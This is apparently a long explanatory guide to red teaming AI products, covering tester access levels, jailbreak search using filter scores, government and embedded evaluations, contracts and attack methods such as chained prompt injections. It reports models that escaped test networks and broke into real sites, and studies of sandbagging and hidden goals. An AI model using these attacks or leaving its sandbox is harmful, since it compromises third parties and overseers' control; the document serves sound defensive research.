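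Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Under Charnock's scheme, a tester who has a helpful-only model and can switch off the filters still has black-box access, although ordinary customers have neither option. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a system's logs and instructions but not the model's weights or training data. A developer that reports "grey-box testing" therefore reveals very little about the testers' access, and it should list what it gave them.

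Outsiders usually get the least inside knowledge. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations are black-box. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes slightly broader access, with trusted outside auditors typically getting grey-box access and only independent researchers and users limited to black-box. In both accounts, white-box access is mainly for the developer's own staff.

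### Which version to hand over

A developer must also choose which version of the system testers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions, and each leaves something out.

| Version | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of dangerous abilities, while the developer can still change the training | How safe the product will be, or everything the model will be able to do after further training |
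| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and which abilities later training has added | How safe the product will be once the remaining safeguards are in place |
| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system | How well refusals and filters work together | Whether the developer would detect and ban a real attacker |
| Released product | How everything works together, including bans and connected tools | Flaws in time to protect the first users |

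Testers may underestimate a version without safeguards if it has not yet had the later rounds of training, known as post-training, because such a model is often hard to use. A helpful-only model is usually better for judging what a model could do for a criminal, since it follows instructions well. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that some findings from early versions will be of no use once the developer has improved the model or added safeguards.

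Being able to switch safeguards on and off is valuable in itself. Suppose the office assistant has three safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the time, or once in 1,000 tries. A tester who makes 200 attempts on the complete system has an 82% chance of seeing no breach at all (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). If he spends the same 200 attempts on one safeguard at a time, with the other two off, he can expect about 20 breaches to study. He may then be able to combine what he has learned into an attack that beats all three. The safeguards probably don't fail independently, since an unusual way of writing a request may confuse the refusals and the filters alike. He therefore has to switch everything back on and test the whole system before he can say how dangerous the attack is.

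### Why a score shortens the search

Suppose an attack consists of 20 choices, such as the wording of 20 phrases, with 10 options for each. Exactly one combination gets past the filter. There are 10^20 combinations, and if the tester learns only whether a whole attempt worked, each failure rules out just one of them. At a million attempts a second, he would need up to

10^20 ÷ 10^6 = 10^14 seconds,

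or about 3 million years.

Now suppose the attacker can see the filter's suspicion score, and that each correct choice lowers it by one point regardless of the other 19 choices. He tries all ten options for the first phrase, keeps the one with the lowest score, and moves on to the second. Because he can search for each phrase separately instead of searching through every combination, he finishes after about 20 × 10 = 200 tries.

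With gradients he could go even faster. In this example the effects of the choices simply add up, so a single gradient calculation would give the effects of all 200 options.

Real systems are less tidy, mainly because choices affect one another. For example, a phrase may help only if another phrase comes before it. If the score changes only when both phrases in a pair are right, a tester who knows the pairs needs up to 1,000 tries, 100 for each of the 10 pairs. With groups of five phrases, he needs up to 4 × 10^5 = 400,000. If the score changes only when all 20 phrases are right, it helps him no more than a yes-or-no answer would. A tester who keeps only improvements can also get stuck at a wording that no single change improves, even though a very different wording would work.

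Scores can mislead an attacker. A model's answers vary, so the attacker may have to repeat a test several times to learn whether a change helped. The filter may also rate a message as harmless because it is too garbled for the model to interpret. Gradients are only a rough guide for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. The attacker has to use the gradient to pick a whole new word and then check whether it works.

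The example also makes the black-box attacker look more helpless than he is. Many combinations may work, and if one in a million does, random guessing will take about a million tries on average. He can learn from the wording of a refusal, and he can start from attacks that other people have published. He can also develop attacks with white-box access to an open model, including its gradients, and then try them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

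### How much difference access makes in experiments

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained AI attackers to beat AI players at a football video game. Attackers that could see the target's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box attackers did after 50 million. The researchers then trained attackers to make GPT-2, a small early language model, produce abusive text. Attackers that could see its activations learned faster, but both groups performed about equally well after 150,000 steps, and the researchers called the improvement on language models modest. The GPT-2 experiment is a poor guide to how much a customer's lack of inside access matters, because both groups could alter the model's activations, which no customer can do, and differed only in whether they could see them.

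Fine-tuning can make a much bigger difference. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model trained to forget hazardous biology, using five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model itself. One of the best versions answered 26% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 70% for the original model. The best input attack raised its score to 28%, and the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%. A black-box tester would have concluded that the model had lost the knowledge, even though most of it was still there.

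The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 model versions. UK AISI then supplied an attack it had kept secret from most of the research team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that on 60. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. This approach is sensible, but it would have underestimated UK AISI's attack on five versions. On many others, it would greatly exaggerate what an ordinary user could get, since the input attacks barely worked. All the versions came from the same small model, so the pattern may not hold for larger systems.

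White-box tools did less well in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and then had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. Given only a chat window, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With a tool that used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target to complete, it succeeded in 58.0%. White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but on harder ones they often helped little or lowered it. One reason was that the agent often failed to use good evidence that a tool produced. A developer could have the same problem with human testers who know how to write jailbreaks but have never worked with activations.

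*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere, describes an exercise in which a team of human testers had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team spent 160 hours prompting the models and examining their activations, and judged only one of the five correctly. It was then allowed to train the models as well, and after another 80 hours it got two right. Five models are too few to measure the benefit of the extra access, and the team had already studied them before getting it. But training on a single correct example made every underperforming model show its full ability, which prompting had not done reliably.

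Access to documents and data can matter as much as access to the model's internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which several teams looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a language model. The teams that found it relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the one team without those samples failed.

These experiments suggest that extra access is most useful when testers know how to use it and it lets them look where the answer is. They are weaker evidence about red teaming a product, because most concern hidden behaviour or suppressed knowledge. None gave similar teams different levels of access to the same finished product and counted the exploits each found.

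### Two collaborations with government testers

Anthropic worked with two government bodies that test AI systems, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The work began with consultations and grew into ongoing tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers attacked several versions of these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

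According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. With the helpful-only versions, they could also see how harmful a model's answer could be and judge whether a jailbreak had produced something equally dangerous. Anthropic also gave them documents on the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and the exact requests its policies prohibited, and let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked. The two sides were in daily contact at critical times.

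The testers found that some early classifiers let harmful material through if the text contained false assurances about it, a form of prompt injection. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also got past the classifiers by disguising requests with ciphers and substituted characters, or by breaking harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic improved its detection and filtering in response. Another universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack wouldn't be enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

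The government testers also built an automated system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step into an effective universal one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the system used the classifier scores, but scores speed up this kind of search.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the access OpenAI gave UK AISI for work that focused on biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal guidance on biological misuse. UK AISI could read the chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning) of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, so testers could see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards and stopped its enforcement system from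 banning the testers' accounts.

In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations to follow up on earlier results. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitors, which the testers found both by hand and with automated attacks. Others described faults in OpenAI's product setup that let harmful material enter or leave unchecked by the moderation system. The testers found these faults by attacking the whole product, and would probably have missed them if they had tested only the monitors.

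OpenAI fixed some of the flaws by changing the product and others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also trained some of its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated methods and triggered many moderation flags. The difficulty of developing the remaining attacks is better evidence of progress than the number of reports.

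Both developers had an interest in describing the work as a success, and neither says how many hours the testers spent or how many flaws they could have found with an ordinary account. UK AISI agrees that the access helped, crediting non-public tools and details of the safeguards in a short post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Neither developer lists weights or gradients among what it shared. The testers apparently found the flaws using documents, scores, monitor reasoning and the ability to switch safeguards off, which is encouraging for developers that are reluctant to share the model itself.

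### Is the test still realistic?

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the monitors' reasoning, the details of the safeguards or an account immune to bans. It says this access let UK AISI find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. The objection is fair, because a developer that treats every such finding as an emergency may spend a month defending against an attack that nobody outside could have developed, and neglect a simpler one that criminals are already using.

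The objection is strongest when an attack needs the special access every time someone uses it. An exploit that works only while the filter is off isn't yet a threat to a product whose filter is always on. But a tester may need the filter's scores only to find an attack, which anyone can then use from an ordinary account. If an attacker found the same exploit by luck and posted it online, thousands of people could copy it.

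Bans fall between these cases. Suppose it takes 400 flagged attempts to develop an exploit, and the developer bans an account after 10. The attacker needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 accounts. This may be enough to discourage a curious teenager, but a criminal gang could easily buy 40 stolen accounts. The bans would work much better if the developer could tell that the same people were behind all 40 accounts.

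Security engineers have another reason not to rely on an attacker's ignorance. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because an army can replace a stolen key in a day but can't quickly replace a design that thousands of people use. A red team that knows how the office assistant's filter works is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a former employee, or for an outsider who has worked it out through patient testing.

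The principle doesn't fit AI perfectly. A filter based on a language model has no short key that the developer can change after a theft. Its weights contain both the secret and the mechanism, and an attacker who had them could search for weaknesses on his own computer without being detected. So the principle supports giving testers the design documents, but it doesn't show that every product should withstand someone who has the weights.

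Whether to test against that stronger attacker depends on how likely he is to exist. Casper and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion as a model that leaked and Llama 2 as one its developer released openly. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its own service. For models like these, an attacker who can change the weights is an ordinary threat. Such an attacker is less likely for a closed model, but Che and colleagues still recommend testing against him. They compare this to designing a building to carry several times its expected load.

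Testers also have less time than attackers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Three testers working eight hours a day can put in 120 hours in a five-day week. If 1,000 people each spend an hour a week trying to break the released product, they will pass that total on the first day. Inside knowledge is one way to make up for this, since testers who can read the design don't have to spend most of their week working it out.

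On balance, developers should give testers more access than attackers have and then correct for that advantage. When testers find an exploit with extra help, they should try it on the complete product from an ordinary account and estimate how many attempts and bans an attacker without that help would have faced. The developer can then tell which flaws need fixing immediately and which can wait for the next version. A developer that tests only under ordinary conditions will get realistic results, but it may not learn about the less urgent flaws until somebody exploits them.

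This correction doesn't stop outsiders from inheriting the developer's assumptions. If the budget allows, a few testers should start without the documents and receive them later.

### Choosing access by the question

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more cautious about access than Casper and colleagues. They argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access but often don't need full access to everything used to build a system. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the auditor states a claim, works out what evidence could disprove it, and asks for the access needed to collect that evidence. They are writing about audits, but the approach works well for red teaming because it stops both sides from arguing about access in general.

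To test the claim that a stranger's e-mail can't make the office assistant leak a customer list, the specialist firm should begin with black-box access to the complete product. One successful attack disproves the claim, and the firm doesn't need the weights to demonstrate it. A week of failed attacks is much weaker evidence, so the developer should then give the firm the filter's scores and the design documents and let it keep trying. The case for deeper access is strongest when a black-box test has found nothing and the developer wants to rely on that result.

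Testers who want to know which safeguard failed need to be able to switch the safeguards off one at a time. To learn what a malicious user could get if every safeguard failed, they need a helpful-only model. They should add fine-tuning if the developer claims that the model lacks some dangerous knowledge, because Che and colleagues' results show that prompts can easily miss knowledge the model still has. If the developer plans to publish the weights, white-box testing with fine-tuning is essential, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. To find out whether the developer ignored a warning, testers need its internal reports, which prompting will not reveal.

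Attackers should get more access when the stakes are higher. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and basic information for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access when a new model is significantly more capable, and white-box access when it is a major leap or when the decision to release depends on the result. For the office assistant, which runs on a closed model and mainly threatens its customers' mail and money, the firm should probably get the code, the filter's scores and a way to switch off each safeguard. It could do without the weights unless the developer decided to publish them.

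## Contracts, secrecy and safe testing conditions

A specialist firm that has the office assistant's code, its filter's scores and a switch for each safeguard could do serious harm by accident, or let a rival learn how the product works. The firm takes risks too, since the developer could accuse it of breaking in or forbid it to publish anything. Before the first attack, the two sides should therefore agree on written terms, which security testers call the rules of engagement.

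### Permission and its limits

Red teams need written authorisation because they do many of the same things as criminals. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and good intentions may not protect a tester. The authorisation should name the testers, the dates, the systems they may attack and someone they can call at any hour. It must also come from whoever controls those systems. The office assistant's developer can permit attacks on its own servers, but the mail server may belong to the customer and the file storage to a cloud company, and both would have to agree.

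A list of off-limits systems protects people who aren't part of the test. For the office assistant, it would include employees' real mailboxes and the system that pays invoices. But such a list can leave the weakest part of the product untested. If the payment system is too important to attack directly, the developer should supply a copy with invented accounts.

Stopping rules define when testers have done enough. A tester who has opened one planted salary record has proved that the payroll file is exposed and has no reason to read the rest. Testers should also stop if they come across real personal data or if the attack starts to affect anyone outside the test. If criminals could already be using a flaw, testers should report it by phone the same day, even if the final report isn't due for a month.

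Some tests produce dangerous material. If a helpful-only model writes usable instructions for growing a virus, the testers' notes become worth stealing. The contract should state who may read such notes, where the testers keep them and when they delete them. Testers can often stop once an expert is satisfied that the model would have given the remaining steps.

The material can also harm testers, who may struggle to stop thinking about violent or sexual content after spending weeks drawing it out of a model. A decent employer describes the material before testers sign up, limits their hours, pays for counselling and lets them leave a topic without losing pay. These arrangements should cover contractors as well as staff, since contractors may be reluctant to complain if they hope for more work.

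### When a test reaches the real world

Testers measuring a model's hacking ability usually switch off the filters that would block an attack, then tell the model to attack a target. If the model can reach the internet from the test network, little may stop it from attacking a real company.

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported such a case in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. An invented target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials for running the site. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards.

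UK AISI had a similar problem the same month, although it had deliberately connected its test to the internet so models could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the simulated networks the models could attack but didn't cover what the models could do on the open internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated network. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations.

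Correct configuration would have prevented Irregular's accident, but it isn't always enough. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test network allowed only one kind of outside traffic, through a service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Testers should plan for the first barrier to fail, because a barrier that contains one model may not contain the next.

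The safest arrangement is to block outside connections by default and put copies of any tools the model needs inside the test network. Before starting, testers should try to reach the internet from inside that network, because telling a model that it has no connection doesn't remove one. Invented targets need domain names that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing. Passwords used in the test shouldn't work anywhere else. If a test needs internet access, the instructions should state what the model may use it for, and someone with the power to cut the connection should watch the traffic.

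OpenAI tightened the controls on its own research network after the Hugging Face attack and accepted that this would slow its research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI later introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring. The company also promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, credentials and stopping conditions.

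If the test copy of the office assistant can send real e-mail, a successful prompt injection might make it order goods from a real supplier. The developer should route all of the copy's mail to a server that delivers nothing outside the test.

### Payment and publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. A fee that depended on a clean result would corrupt the test. If testers are paid for each flaw, ten easy flaws may earn more than one difficult and dangerous one. That may be tolerable in a bug bounty, but it is a poor way to pay a firm for an overall judgement.

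Contract excerpts that OpenAI released make the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract confidential. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. One excerpt ends most of the secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish what they learned from the publicly available version.

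Some secrecy is reasonable while a flaw remains unrepaired. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the excerpts don't limit its refusals to those grounds, so in principle it could block a finding merely because it was embarrassing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The need to check for trade secrets explains the lawyers' involvement better than that of the communications staff.

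A fairer contract would list the grounds for withholding information and set a deadline for the developer's review. It would also let the testers tell readers when something important is missing.

### Three ways to protect secrets

Developers worry that giving outside testers deep access will leak their models or methods. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce this risk while keeping the model's weights on the developer's servers.

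The technical method is a remote interface. The tester sends in an experiment, the developer's server runs it on the real model, and the tester receives the result. In one version, testers get full access to a mock model and mock data, design their tests on them, and submit the finished tests to run on the real ones. A remote interface saves travel, but the developer has to build it, and testers may be unable to run experiments that its engineers didn't foresee.

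Casper and colleagues warn that test results can also expose a model's weights, which a tester could calculate from their products with the model's activations. If the tester knows that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 6, the weight must be 3. With enough such results, the tester could recover much of the model without downloading it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

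An interface can also protect the tester's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A developer that knew the prompts could train its model to pass the test without making the model safer. Google DeepMind staff expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies, which may not want a company to see their prompts.

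The physical method is to bring testers into a secure room at the developer's premises, where they can work with the model directly. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Testers can change an experiment as they go, which is much harder through a fixed interface. But they have to travel, and the developer has to provide space and staff, so fewer people can take part. Visitors may also have less reason than employees to follow the developer's security rules, because they won't lose their jobs for breaking them.

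Legal protection for developers' secrets relies on confidentiality agreements, training and rules against conflicts of interest. Financial auditors already see valuable secrets under such rules, which American law backs with penalties. But penalties for a leak can't make the information secret again. Strict confidentiality terms may also keep testers from publishing findings that reveal no secrets. Developers can exaggerate the danger from outsiders. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than outside testers to take secrets to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

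### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried combining physical and legal protection in a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each placed one researcher inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

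METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. A reader of the summary therefore can't tell whether it leaves out an important finding. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

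OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The contract for a test like this should include a second visit by the testers, because those who found a flaw are well placed to judge whether the repair works.

Deep access is much less useful if nobody has time to read what it uncovers. If both researchers in the pilot worked every weekday, they spent a total of 2 × 16 = 32 working days on it. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer had even less time inside. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days on site and ended with six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

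### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's premises or systems, and to give them access comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for its assessors.

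Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies initially wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, and still did on October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. That would be an improvement on the summer pilot.

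Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, an Accenture company was a poor choice, however good Faculty's staff may be.

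Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomes the step but says six people can't audit such a large company, because they would have to design their own tests while reading more internal material than they could finish. He is right about the limits, but six people can still examine a few important claims thoroughly if they choose the claims themselves.

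OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four assessors that have quite different jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
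| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
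| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms improve on the summer pilot's by providing more working time and limiting redactions. Six people working full time would provide about 500 working days (6 people × 17 weeks × 5 days). OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

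The terms still fall well short of an employee's access. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee worried about a safeguard may well hesitate to say so if the company will hear about the conversation first.

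OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements are useful for studying particular questions, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

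### Researchers nobody invited

Most people who could find a flaw in an AI product will never have a contract with its developer. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a graduate student who tests a jailbreak from her own account may be breaking the rules even if she reports it promptly. Her requests also look much like a criminal's. OpenAI had to stop its enforcement system from banning UK AISI's testers, but an uninvited researcher has no such exemption. She may lose her account halfway through a study, or never start it for fear of a lawsuit.

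In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a legal and technical safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith. In the legal part, the developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the technical part, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. Researchers need both protections because either a lawsuit or a suspended account could stop their work.

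A criminal could pose as a researcher to claim the protection of a safe harbour. A developer could reduce this risk by asking researchers to register, or by letting a university or another independent body vouch for them. It could also restore suspended accounts on appeal instead of exempting them in advance, although a researcher might then lose weeks of work waiting for an answer. A safe harbour needn't protect someone who steals real users' data or sells an exploit. It also can't authorise attacks on other companies' systems, so a student who tested the office assistant would still need her own mailbox.

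Bug bounties give some outsiders permission to test, but often only for particular products and kinds of flaw. OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent covered only biological and chemical questions, so someone who noticed that the agent leaked e-mail would have needed permission under another policy. Before testing, an uninvited researcher should read the developer's current terms and its policy on reporting flaws, and ask in writing about anything unclear. A developer that wants such reports can help by stating in one place what outsiders may test, how to report flaws and what protection they will have.

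## Carrying out the attack

Once both sides have agreed on the terms, the testers map the system, guess where it might be weak and check the guess with as little effort as they can. If the guess looks right, they refine the attack, combine it with other weaknesses, prove that it would cause harm and record it so that somebody else can repeat it. They often have to go back a step, because a failed attack may reveal something about the system that they need to add to the map.

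Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. The team describes each attack in terms of the system, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques and steps they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and its impact. When planning an attack, the team starts with the impact and works backwards.

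Testers can imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's testers, for example, have played people in distress who ask a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a user to receive harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract it on purpose.

### Mapping the system

A map of the system should show everything the system reads, everything it can do and every component in between. Besides e-mail and shared files, the office assistant reads attachments, file names, calendar invitations and any text inside pictures. The components include the language model, the filter, the log and a program that converts attachments into text. The testers then look for routes from an input a stranger can write to an action that could do damage.

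An outside tester can work out part of how the system is built by using the product and prompting it to list its tools, although the list may be wrong. An insider can save the tester days by providing a diagram of how data moves through the system and a list of components with their version numbers.

Version numbers matter because the weakest component may have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's team tested an AI video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. The testers found that a specially made file could cause the service to send requests to machines inside the company's network that the uploader couldn't reach directly, a flaw called server-side request forgery. Retraining the model would not have helped. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. An outsider who knew the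 version number could have looked up its known flaws before testing anything.

The map should also include the model's capabilities, since these determine which attacks are worth trying. A small model may be unable to decode Base64, an encoding that turns words into strings of letters and digits, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of time to test such a model with encoded instructions. A larger model may decode the instructions and follow them. Developers usually know which languages and encodings their model handles well and can easily tell the testers.

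### From a guess to a working attack

A good hypothesis is specific enough to be proved wrong. Testers can act on "The filter reads the text of an e-mail but not the text in an attached picture" more easily than on "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection." An insider may be able to confirm the specific hypothesis immediately, or may recall that an engineer fixed the flaw after a colleague reported it. The outsider should still ask to see the fix, because it may cover less than the insider remembers.

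Microsoft's testers found a weakness in a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers placed the same requests on top of an image. They discovered this after trying several techniques, and the one that worked took very little skill.

Testers can first check a hypothesis harmlessly, by planting an instruction to include a certain unusual word in the summary rather than trying to steal the customer list. If the word appears, the assistant has obeyed text from that source. Testing 6 places where a stranger could put an instruction, with 5 wordings for each and 4 attempts at each wording, takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 attempts, which a simple script can run in an afternoon. The testers can then spend the rest of the week on the two or three most promising places. They shouldn't rule out the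 others, since those attempts may have failed only because of poor wording.

To refine an attack, testers need to know why the last attempt failed. An outsider could spend a day rewording an e-mail to influence the model, not knowing that the mail server had removed the important part before the model saw it. An insider who can read the logs could point this out immediately. Filter scores also help explain failures, and they can guide the search for an attack that works.

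Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first. In their experience, attacks written by hand often work as well as attacks that use gradients, and sometimes better. Gradients also take a lot of computation, and real attackers rarely have the access needed to compute them. The researchers cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled an AI phishing detector, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. The advice is sensible for a team with a week to spend, but the evidence is weaker about what a well-funded attacker would do, because investigators are most likely to miss the most sophisticated attacks.

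### Combining weaknesses

Several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one. In one Microsoft operation, the testers began with prompt injections in a language rare in training data, which revealed the names of the system's internal functions. The names alone were of little use to an attacker, but the testers then hid instructions in outside content that made the model write a script calling those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data.

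Testers can look systematically for combinations of weaknesses. For every weakness, even one that seems useless, they should note what an attacker would need to exploit it and would gain by doing so. If one weakness provides what another requires, the two are worth trying together.

CAISI's test of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 shows how understanding a system's architecture can help testers attack it. OpenAI had given CAISI's team early access, so the testers already understood the architecture when they attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws in the product's conventional software. Under certain circumstances, these flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access during a session, and then impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

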